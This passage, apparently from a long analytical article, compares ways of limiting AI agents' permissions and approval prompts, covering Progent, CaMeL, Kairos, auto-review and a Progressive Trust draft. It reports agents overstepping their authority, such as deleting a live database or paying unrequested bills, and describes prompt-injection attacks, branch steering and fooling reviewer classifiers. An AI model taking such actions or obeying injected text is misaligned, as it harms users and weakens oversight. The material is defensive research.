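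This separation is less practical for a job that needs both email and the web throughout, such as checking every supplier's email against the supplier's website. The user would have to copy information across by hand for each supplier, which removes most of the reason for using an agent. OpenAI's check on web addresses suits such a job better, although its predecessor had been in place for less than two months when Radware reported a way around it.

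## Research systems that fit an agent's permissions to the task

A mail service fixes its scopes in advance, but the access a task needs isn't known until the user makes a request. If the user says "reply to Bob about Tuesday's meeting", an assistant has to read Bob's emails, check one day of the calendar and send one message. Gmail's coarse scopes would let it read the whole mailbox and write to anyone.

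Researchers have tried to close this gap with a second check between the agent and its tools. The check can stop the agent from using access that the current task doesn't need. But the token stays as broad as before, so the check doesn't stop someone who steals the token.

### A policy for one email

An agent acts by making tool calls. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. A policy is a set of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For the reply to Bob, three rules might be enough:

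- Allow a mail search if the sender is Bob.
- Allow a look at the calendar if the date is Tuesday.
- Allow an outgoing email if Bob is the only recipient.

The software blocks every call that matches none of these.

| What the agent tries | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Search for Bob's emails | Passes |
| Read Tuesday's calendar | Passes |
| Send a reply to Bob | Passes |
| Send the reply to Bob and Carol | Fails, because of the second recipient |
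| Search for password-reset emails | Fails, because the sender isn't Bob |
| Delete Bob's email | Fails, because no rule covers deletion |

A policy like this could also have saved Summer Yue's inbox, since software enforces it outside the model.

Even this small policy has problems. If Bob writes that Carol now runs the meeting and should get a copy, the software will block a legitimate reply that copies her. None of the three rules checks the body of the email, so the agent could also tell Bob about a medical appointment on Tuesday's calendar.

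### Progent: checking each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes a policy for each request and revises it as the agent works:

1. Before the agent reads any mail, a language model turns the user's request into a first policy. No stranger's text has reached the model at this point.
2. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy. When it blocks a call, the agent normally gets an error message that explains why and tells it to continue with the user's task.
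3. After a call, a model judges whether the policy might need to change. It sees which call the agent made but not what came back. If it answers yes, a model then reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the new policy takes effect automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval.

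In Shi and colleagues' example, an agent with permission to post on Slack learns its user's Slack name. The new policy is narrower, allowing messages only to that name, so it takes effect without approval. Adding Carol or an attacker's address to the reply would widen the policy, so either change would need approval. The solver can detect that a change expands access, but it can't determine whether the expansion is appropriate.

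The usual test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and Slack, and places the attacker's text where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), fixed checks then inspect the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether money moved. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, so a low attack success rate on it is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

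Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that the agent still completed about as many tasks. When the first policy was left unchanged, the share fell to 2.5%.

The 1.0% came from a test that approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. Step 4 therefore gave no protection in that test, and the protection came from the model that wrote the policies. When a simulated reviewer removed inappropriate rules, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues also attacked the policy-writing model itself, which raised the success rate only slightly.

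GPT-4o is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, which means much of the improvement over GPT-4o came from the model.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Progent lets an agent read text from strangers, then checks what the agent does next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do.

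For the reply to Bob, the planning model would see the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It would write a short program that finds Bob's latest email, extracts his question, looks up Tuesday, drafts an answer and sends it to Bob. Separate software would run the program and make the tool calls, passing any email text that needs interpreting to a second model that has no tools.

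If the email contains instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, they may influence the second model's output. But that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does. The most the model can do is return a bad value, such as a misleading draft.

The data an agent reads can still do harm even if it can't change the agent's plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that looks up a company report online and emails a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can't add a step to the plan, but can get harmful content into the email.

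CaMeL labels each value with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. CaMeL checks these labels before each tool call. A CaMeL policy could refuse a request like the one in ShadowLeak because the attacker's website isn't among the permitted readers.

Text from strangers can also influence which part of the program runs. If the program accepts Bob's proposed time if the user is free then, and suggests Wednesday otherwise, Bob's email helps determine which reply is sent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". The email can select among the options the planner wrote but can't add a new one.

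Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models. They adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent assigns work to several specialist agents, and ran 949 attack cases on each model. They left CaMeL's data rules switched off, so the results show only the effect of the fixed plan.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
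| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL had no room to improve GPT-5.5's resistance to attacks. The benchmark's stock attacks have become too weak to measure what a defence adds to the strongest models. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their attempts succeeded against every leading model tested.

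The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. The coordinating agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to the Slack agent, which treated the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't access, and no attacks succeeded after that.

### What a fixed plan costs

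CaMeL's protection keeps agents from finishing much of their ordinary work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 when it used Progent.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, and the task turned out to need a step that the program didn't include. "Do what Bob asks in his email" is an extreme case, since every step after reading the email depends on its contents.

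Stronger models seem to plan around this better. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That is still a large loss for a user whose model already resists the simple attacks.

### Labels that stay fixed

Progent and CaMeL both start from the user's request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) uses mandatory access control, an older idea from operating systems in which an administrator sets rules that the programs running under them can't change.

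The SEAgent system gives every agent, tool and database a fixed label. It records how information moves between them and checks that path against a set of rules to decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user.

One of their examples is a smart home where guests can leave messages and only the owner can have the agent open the front door. If the owner asks to hear the messages, a guest's text might get the agent to open the door with the owner's authority, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. A rule that guests' messages may not influence calls to the door tool would prevent this without anyone having to work out what the owner's request required.

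Fixed labels work better for a front door than for email. A similar rule for email might prevent outsiders' text from leading to an outgoing message. But every reply to Bob is a response to an outsider's text, so the rule would block ordinary work or keep asking the user for approval.

Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. They tested security on two attack benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and task completion on two others. Measuring both security and task completion on the same benchmarks would be more convincing, because a system can prevent every attack by blocking too much.

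Ji and colleagues also designed SEAgent on the assumption that an agent exceeds its authority only when an outside attacker prompts it to. Their evidence is therefore about attacks, and is of little use for judging how well SEAgent restrains an overeager agent, such as one that pays a bill nobody asked it to pay.

### Kairos: holding an action until more is known

A check that must immediately allow or block each call will get some of them wrong. The email to Bob and Carol looks the same whether Bob asked for Carol to be copied or an attacker invented the request. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of waiting.

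The operator of Kairos writes a short file listing the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it. If the recipient's address comes from the user's request and the message contains nothing the recipient shouldn't see, Kairos allows the email. If the address appears only in an email the agent has read, Kairos holds the message and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. Before anything irreversible happens, a second language model reviews the request and what the agent has done since, then releases or refuses the message.

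If the agent needs a web page to continue, the second model has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out.

Hempel and colleagues also retested the older defences on AgentDojo, without a person to approve anything. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | GPT-4.1: attacks | GPT-4.1: tasks | Qwen3.6-35B: attacks | Qwen3.6-35B: tasks |
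| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.3% | 84.6% |

Progent does much worse here than in its own evaluation, where Shi and colleagues used different models and left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a particular hotel. Those differences may not explain the whole gap. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once and were comparing their own system with rivals, so the small differences are weak evidence. But CaMeL's loss of more than half the tasks is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with the result in *SecureClaw*.

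Much of Kairos's advantage comes from the waiting. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything the file didn't clearly permit, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded about as rarely as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks.

### Open-ended tasks and attackers who adapt

In many AgentDojo tasks, the request already indicates which actions the agent will need. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks in which the agent finds this out as it works, and its results are quite different. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.3% to 6.7%. Attacks may have failed largely because Progent blocked nearly all of the agent's work.

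Kairos also limited successful attacks to 1.7% and completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks. When an attack was under way, it completed 37.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Holding one action had little effect on task completion, but completion fell much more when tasks had to continue past two or more held actions. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this test because it fixes its program before the task begins.

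The other weakness of the older scores is that they came from attacks that never changed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests this by using a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, with no feedback except whether the last attempt worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 52.4% of these attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.7% with Progent and 8.8% with Kairos. Both defences kept task completion within a few percentage points of the undefended agent's 66.7%.

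Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked could probably do better. Both tests used models from 2024, so they are better evidence about the defences than about how often an attack would succeed against a current assistant.

### Who writes the policy?

Someone has to decide that an agent replying to Bob needs access to Tuesday's calendar but not Wednesday's. Few users would write three rules before every email, and developers can't foresee every request. Experts also make mistakes, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing such policies by hand as error-prone, even with Progent's checking tools.

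CaMeL's data rules have the same weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. It found that 23.1% succeeded under CaMeL's normal rules and none under its strict ones.

Having a model write the policy saves the user work, but the first draft can be only as precise as the request. "Sort things out with the landlord" could justify permission to pay a deposit. For cases like this, Progent lets an organisation, a developer or the user add rules that apply to every task and that the model can't loosen. A rule against paying anyone new would still apply, however the model interpreted the landlord request.

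Later drafts of the policy are riskier because the model has already read outside text. Progent sends any increase in access for approval, and Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy changes needed it. That is encouraging, but those few changes include the hardest cases, where something the agent found during the task has led it to ask for more access, which is also how an attack would look. The simulated reviewer who let no attacks through was designed to be security-conscious, and real users may not be.

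Kairos can instead send these decisions to a second model. This saves the user from interruptions, but an attacker can try to manipulate the second model too. The attacks that still worked in the AutoDojo test involved users who had told the agent to follow a document. The second model treated the attacker's instructions in that document as authorised by the user. A firm rule in Kairos's file can prevent this because the second model can't override a refusal, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand.

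A permission policy cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. For example, if a hotel's web page persuades an agent to book a worse room, the agent still has permission to make that booking. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope.

### Why clicks are hard to judge

All these rules depend on actions that software can identify. The action "Send an email to Bob" specifies a tool and a recipient. A browser agent may instead click at a point on the screen, and that click could open, send or delete a message, depending on what the page shows. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies for clicks and keystrokes.

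Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover such agents. They suggest that a future version could confine clicks to one region of the screen. That might keep an agent inside the mail program, but if the region contained both Reply and Delete, the agent could click either.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. But a plan made in advance still depends on what the screen shows, and an attacker may control part of the screen. The system had difficulty distinguishing fake cookie notices from real ones without also rejecting harmless pages.

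Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate, which applies its rules at a more promising point, the requests a browser sends to websites. When someone clicks Send, for example, the browser sends the mail service a request with a definite meaning that the click itself lacks. ceLLMate relies on website developers to describe what the requests do, and turning a user's sentence into rules for these requests remains an open problem.

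The command line raises a similar difficulty. If a policy allows OpenClaw to run a script, a check on tool calls treats everything the script does as one permitted action. Kairos handles this better by running the agent inside a virtual machine and monitoring the files and network requests that cross its boundary. A script can't avoid this check, but Kairos no longer has access to the tool names, so it can enforce fewer kinds of rule and must leave more to the second model.

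The benchmark scores don't show how much that matters. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos to named tool calls. Kairos's 2.7% result therefore comes from a setting where every action had a clear label.

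## OpenAI's dots and Claude Code: when an agent asks for approval

No attacks got past Progent when a simulated reviewer removed every inappropriate rule. In a consumer product, the reviewer is the account owner, who may be answering on a phone while doing something else. OpenAI and Anthropic built agents that ask for approval before certain actions, and during 2026 both companies changed them to ask less often.

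### ChatGPT agent and the browser takeover

OpenAI has merged Operator, an early browser agent, into ChatGPT agent, which can also run code and use connected apps such as Gmail. Under the rules OpenAI described in June 2026, the agent asks for confirmation before "high-impact actions" and works on some sites only in "watch mode", where the user must supervise it. When a task requires a login, the agent pauses and asks the user to take over its browser.

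The takeover works because the agent sees web pages as screenshots. While the user is in control, OpenAI takes no screenshots, so the user can type a password without showing it to the agent. When the user hands the browser back, the agent tries to continue from where it stopped.

Afterwards, the agent's browser is signed in to the account. The browser also keeps its cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in, between sessions. A user who logs in for one task may therefore accidentally give the agent ongoing access. To end that access, the user has to sign out of the site and clear the cookies.

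These rules suit a person who stays near the screen for the five to thirty minutes a task usually takes. They work less well when a user has set ChatGPT agent to repeat a task every day, week or month. If the agent needs a confirmation at six in the morning, it may have to wait until the user wakes up.

A confirmation rule can also fail because the agent doesn't ask. In *GPT 5.5* (April 2026), the blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's safety report on that model, which gave it a score of 94% for confirmations in general and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. If 94% is the share of necessary confirmations that the model requested, it missed about one in 17. The high score for financial transactions is reassuring, but thezvi worries that it may not extend to risks nobody thought to test.

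Paying attention can't protect a user from this kind of failure, because no approval prompt appears unless software outside the model pauses the action.

### What dots may do without asking

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. Its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". A dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. At launch it could connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved it.

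An agent that looks for work by itself needs rules for when its user hasn't asked for anything. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes the several kinds of rules OpenAI combined.

| Rule | Effect | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only background research | The dot can look for useful things to do, but its tools can't send or change anything | OpenAI |
| Reserved actions | The user must do some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password | OpenAI |
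| Built-in rules | The dot acts alone in some cases and asks in others | OpenAI |
| Custom Rules | The dot may take an action alone, must ask first, or may not take it | The user |
| Auto-review | A separate check compares an action with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements | OpenAI, using the user's instructions |

The read-only rule is the firmest of these. It applies to the dot's unprompted work, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that the tools for this work can't directly send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither the dot nor the user's Custom Rules can lift these limits. The dot could notice the missing invoice with read access alone, and needed further permission only to send it.

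This also makes data theft harder. A dot doing background research can read an email like the one in ShadowLeak, but it has no browser it could use to send private details to an attacker.

However, the dot can save private notes from this research, and those notes might affect what it does once it has its other tools back. A malicious email might get it to record something false at night and act on it in the morning. OpenAI applies its usual checks to what the dot does with its findings, so an attacker would still have to get past those.

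The read-only rule also applies only to work that a dot starts by itself. Scheduled tasks, such as a calendar check every morning, follow different rules. According to Search Engine Journal, dots share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex. Suppose a user lets ChatGPT edit calendar events without asking because she is there to watch. Unless her Custom Rules are stricter, a dot may also be able to edit them without asking when she isn't watching.

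### Rules that users write

Custom Rules let a user decide which actions need approval, though deciding is difficult. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests some wording. Its email rule lets the dot draft messages but requires approval of the exact text and recipients for each message. Under the shopping rule, a budget limits spending but doesn't authorise a purchase. Another rule forbids the dot from turning a single request into permanent monitoring.

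Each of these rules prevents a mistake that a reasonable assistant might make. Most people who approve a reply to their landlord wouldn't think to say whether they mean that one email, all emails to the landlord, or all similar replies, so the dot could take the approval to mean any of these.

A rule written in ordinary language could fail, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did, unless software outside the model enforces it. Auto-review adds a second check that could catch such a failure in dots. Tom's Guide warns that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict access, and recommends disconnecting any app a dot shouldn't use.

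A dot should be easier to stop than Yue's agent, because the user can pause the dot from its profile. But pausing it may not stop scheduled tasks or work that it has handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex. The user may have to stop each of those separately.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch, in simulated workplaces with the default confirmation policy. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI classed 3% of the outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were deliberately hard, so 3% isn't a forecast for everyday use. Both models worked under the same policy, so the comparison shows an improvement in the model but doesn't show how much the approval prompts contributed.

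### Complaints about repeated requests

ChatGPT users had complained about approval prompts before dots existed. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes keeping a list of programming work in Notion, a notes and project app. ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it changed a field, such as a task's status. The user approved every request and found that the interruptions made the work needlessly slow.

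This is one person's complaint, but it describes the usual conditions for approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts start approving them without reading. A user who has approved 200 status changes will probably approve the next request, even if it does something else. OpenAI raised the same concern about warnings on web links when it explained why it had rejected a strict list of trusted sites.

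The user suggested that ChatGPT could always allow one specific action in one app, always allow changes to selected Notion pages, or allow bulk changes for the next 30 minutes. These options would limit permission by action, data and duration, respectively, and each would be much narrower than switching off the prompts.

OpenAI describes coarser controls for connected apps. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads information or makes a change, and under "Allow read actions" it can read without asking. These settings don't change the access the outside service has granted.

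OpenAI draws a similar line for the agents that organisations build in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that a person must approve any action that can change something, but that the agent's author can change this default. An author who finds the prompts annoying during testing may remove them for colleagues who never saw them.

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the update also made a dot "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", though it still checks before important actions. This implies that dots had been asking for permission that users had already given.

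The improvement is welcome if the dot remembers correctly what its user approved. But the landlord problem applies here too, because "permission you've already given" could mean one email or a whole category of them. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how a dot tells these apart, and gives no figures for how many requests the update removes or how often a dot now wrongly treats an action as already approved.

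The same update added more ways for users to approve an action once and let the dot complete it. A dot can now fill in a saved login if the user approves, so the user no longer has to take over the browser and type it. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, still requires the user to approve every purchase.

### Letting a second model answer the prompts

This problem arose earlier with programming agents, because they may run hundreds of commands in a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes how it arose in Codex. In its default mode, Codex could read files, edit those in a designated folder and run commands within a sandbox. Anything else had to wait for the user's approval, even though it was often a simple script or a routine network request. The alternative was Full Access mode, in which the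 environment enforced no rules.

The prompts were meant to make Codex safer, but the waiting frustrated users, and some switched to Full Access, which has no prompts and no sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues treat this as a security problem in its own right, which seems correct because a strict default protects only the people who keep it.

In April 2026, OpenAI added a third mode, auto-review, in which a separate agent answers the approval prompts. The researchers illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI.

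| What happened to the action | Number |
| --- | --- |
| It ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused it, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| The reviewer refused it, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user would have faced 720 prompts under the default mode but saw only three with auto-review. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with the researchers' general figure of roughly 200. They caution that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

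Most people stop reading approval requests carefully when nearly all of them are fine. Going by the same figures, a person in the reviewer's place would have approved about 100 requests for every one worth refusing, if the reviewer judged these actions correctly.

The 99% approval rate is weak evidence of safety, however, because nearly all the requests could have been harmless, or the reviewer could have been too lenient. Trębacz and colleagues report good results on tests with dangerous actions and say that auto-review still catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped". Interpreting the approval rate would require knowing how many harmful actions were among the 713.

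Claude Code's auto mode also replaces approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made this mode the default, while OpenAI introduced auto-review as an option.

If a classifier blocks a harmless command, Claude Code loses some time and may find another way, as Codex did four of the seven times it was refused. When the classifier allows a harmful command, the user may find out only from the damage. A company can make mistaken blocks rare by approving nearly everything, so a low rate of interruptions is poor evidence that the classifier stops harmful commands.

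Overeager actions are particularly hard for a classifier to catch because it has to determine what the user authorised as well as what the command does. The same command, such as deleting an old folder, may be what one user wanted but disastrous for another. The only evidence of what the user authorised may be a short request typed an hour earlier.

A model's main advantage over a human reviewer is that it doesn't get bored. But an attacker can try to fool it, as Johann Rehberger did with Claude Code's auto mode. Although a tired person might be fooled too, an attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used classifier can exploit it against many users at once.

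OpenAI's figures are self-reported and cover programming, so they may not apply to email or payments. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo many mistakes. The sandbox in OpenAI's example also handled 93% of the actions before anyone had to judge them. An email assistant could read and draft under a similar arrangement, but emails and payments leave the owner's control as soon as the assistant sends them.

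### How many prompts are worth keeping

Fewer prompts might help a user catch more harmful requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is for a harmful action. A harmful request then arrives about every 20 days. If the user is tired of prompts and catches only half of the harmful requests, one gets through about every 40 days.

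Now suppose the agent asks only about the day's five most consequential actions, and the user has time to read them and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If all the harmful actions are among those five, a harmful request still arrives every 20 days, but the user approves one only about every 200 days.

That result depends on choosing the right five actions to review. The other 45 now go ahead unchecked, so any harmful ones among them succeed.

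| Share of harmful actions that fall among the five | One gets through about every |
| --- | --- |
| All | 200 days |
| 80% | 71 days |
| 56% | 40 days |
| 50% | 36 days |

With these numbers, the short list is safer only if it includes more than about 56% of the harmful actions. Below that, the user would be safer seeing all 50 prompts, even with less attention to each. If an automatic reviewer checked the other 45 actions and caught half of the harmful ones, the interval in the 80% row would rise from 71 days to 111.

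The gain also depends on the user reading the prompts more carefully. A user who still caught only half of the harmful requests would be no safer with five prompts than with 50, though they would be interrupted less often.

The calculation counts every harmful action equally, which understates the case for the short list. If the five prompts cover payments, deletions and outgoing mail, the mistakes made without a prompt should mostly be small, such as a wrong status in Notion that takes a moment to correct. But an agent can't always tell from the type of action whether it is consequential. It would use the same tool to tell the landlord "Tuesday works for me" or "I'm giving notice on the flat".

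Users have preferences that a classifier may not take into account. Tom's Guide gives the example of a dot that negotiates a lower internet bill. Its owner might want it to write to the provider but not to threaten to cancel the service. A reviewer that looks for dangerous actions could easily let such a threat pass because it isn't malicious. The owner would catch it if the approval prompt showed the full email, but probably not if the prompt only requested permission to message the provider.

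## A proposal to widen an agent's access as its record grows

People usually loosen an agent's approval requirements because they are tired of the prompts, which has little to do with how reliable the agent is. It would be better to widen access when a task needs it, as some services already do, or when the agent has built up a good record, as a 2026 proposal suggests.

### Asking for more when a task needs it

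Google lets an app request scopes as it needs them, which it calls incremental authorization. A mail app can request permission to read mail when the user signs up, and to send mail only when the user first writes a message. The Model Context Protocol (2025), the standard behind Google's Gmail connector for agents, added a similar step-up request for more scopes in its November revision.

WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test of this with a staff directory. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the exchange should go like this:

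1. The agent's software connects with a token for reading employee records and lists the employees.
2. It tries to change one employee's record. The server refuses the call, reports that the scope is insufficient and names the missing one, which is permission to write.
3. The software adds the new scope to the ones it already had and sends the whole set to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server asks the user, if it needs to, and issues a new token.
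5. The software tries the refused call again, this time with the wider token.

The user therefore gets the request when its purpose is clear. But the exchange has no step for giving the write permission back, so an assistant that needed to send one email in March may still be able to send email in September. The software requests its old scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose them. The July 2026 version clarified this, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol.

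The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't name the scopes it needs when the agent connects, the software asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

A step-up request also doesn't check whether the user is still present. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The call succeeds because the token is valid and its scope covers the deletion.

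Support for step-up requests was still patchy in 2026. WunderGraph's engineers found that the problem hadn't been solved, though they had assumed it had. A user of the programming tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the only way to approve a wider scope was to log out completely and start again. People who have to do that will be tempted to grant every permission the first time.

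None of this depends on the agent's past behavior, so an agent that has failed a hundred tasks can make the same request as one with a clean record.

### What the Progressive Trust draft records

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a way to take an agent's record into account. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Tom Sato, who works at the Japanese company MyAuberge, posted the first version in May 2026. The IETF's *I-D Action* (2026) announced the fourth on September 5, and that version expires on March 5, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

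The draft is an individual submission, so it doesn't have the IETF's endorsement. Sato intends it to become a standard, but in June its IETF status page showed no stream, meaning no route towards publication.

Sato's design places enforcement software between the agent and whatever it acts on. The software checks each action against the operator's rules and keeps a signed log that the agent can't alter. It uses that log to calculate five scores for the agent, each between 0 and 1.

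| Question | The score rises when | The score falls when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it know what it doesn't know? | The agent is confident and the rules permit the action | The agent is confident and the rules refuse the action |
| Does it ask for help at the right moments? | A person considers the request, then approves, redirects or stops the action | A person approves within 30 seconds, or nobody answers an urgent request |
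| Does it finish what it starts? | The session reaches its goal | The session ends in a rule violation or a revocation |
| Does it avoid decisions it later reverses? | The agent rarely undoes its own actions | The agent often undoes them (at 5% of actions, the score is zero) |
| When told no, does it adapt? | The agent changes its approach and succeeds | The agent keeps repeating the refused request |

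These scores measure how well an agent works within the rules, so an agent can do harm and still score well. Suppose a bill-paying agent receives a convincing fake invoice for an amount the rules allow. If it pays with high confidence, finishes its task, and nobody notices the fraud, its scores go up.

The score for asking also depends partly on the owner. An owner who is tired of prompts and approves them in five seconds lowers the agent's score, even if the agent was right to ask. If the owner is asleep when an urgent request arrives, the agent gets a strongly negative mark. Tuning an agent to score well could make it ask too rarely.

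### How a score becomes authority

Every score starts at 0.5. The software can recommend raising the agent's authority by one step on a three-level scale once all five scores reach the operator's thresholds, each is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the agent has had no strongly negative mark for 30 days. A person must approve the increase and issue a new signed credential, and Sato doesn't let operators switch this requirement off.

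In his worked example, a travel-booking agent reaches its goal in 26 of 30 sessions, and its owner raises it from the second step to the third and highest. The numbers don't come from a real agent.

Some access can still widen without a new decision by the owner. An operator can write a rule that makes an action available once the scores are high enough. Sato's sample rule covers an action labelled "health read" on a travel booking. The rule can't allow access beyond what the owner's credential permits, but the owner may have agreed to that limit months earlier. Operators can also let an agent with high scores stop for approval less often.

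When an agent stops, the owner sees a summary of its record. In Sato's example, the agent meets an unfamiliar problem and asks for help, and the owner reads of "a strong behavioral track record across 30 sessions". The record is useful background, but it could also encourage the owner to approve quickly in a situation the 30 sessions didn't cover.

Scores decay when an agent is idle. The score for asking at the right moments moves halfway to 0.5 in 45 days, so 0.88 becomes 0.69. Decay alone doesn't reduce the agent's authority. In the worked example, the booking agent keeps the highest level after 45 idle days because none of its scores has fallen far enough to trigger a review.

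The draft is inconsistent about bad records. One rule lets a score below 0.5 drift back up while the agent is idle, so an agent with a poor record could recover by doing nothing. Another rule forbids any rise without new evidence. Sato's introduction also allows automatic cuts in authority after strongly negative marks, but his detailed rules allow them only for the least urgent recommendations and make the serious ones wait for a person. That seems backwards, because if an agent is deleting someone's mail, cutting its access before asking a person would do less damage.

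### What 200 successes prove

Sato contrasts a new agent with one that has completed 200 sessions. If the second agent has made 200 purchases without a failure, that record is strong evidence that it can be trusted with small purchases.

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the agent has done anything. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 200 successes in a row is (1 − p)^200, so the clean record makes high failure rates very unlikely. The probability that the true rate is above some value x works out as (1 − x)^201. Setting this to 5% gives:

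x = 1 − 0.05^(1/201) ≈ 0.0148

There is then a 95% chance that the agent fails less than about 1.5% of the time. If a failure loses the whole amount, the expected loss is at most about $0.30 on a $20 purchase, but about $300 on a $20,000 transfer.

| Successes, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Expected loss on $20 | Expected loss on $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.3% | $2.66 | $2,660 |
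| 200 | 1.5% | $0.30 | $300 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | $0.03 | $30 |

The 20-success row corresponds to Sato's minimum number of sessions. An agent with a perfect record over those 20 sessions could still have a failure rate as high as 13%, which is fine for booking a table but not for moving someone's savings. To bring the bound on the expected loss from the $20,000 transfer down to $0.30, the agent would need about 200,000 successes in a row, which would take 55 years at ten a day.

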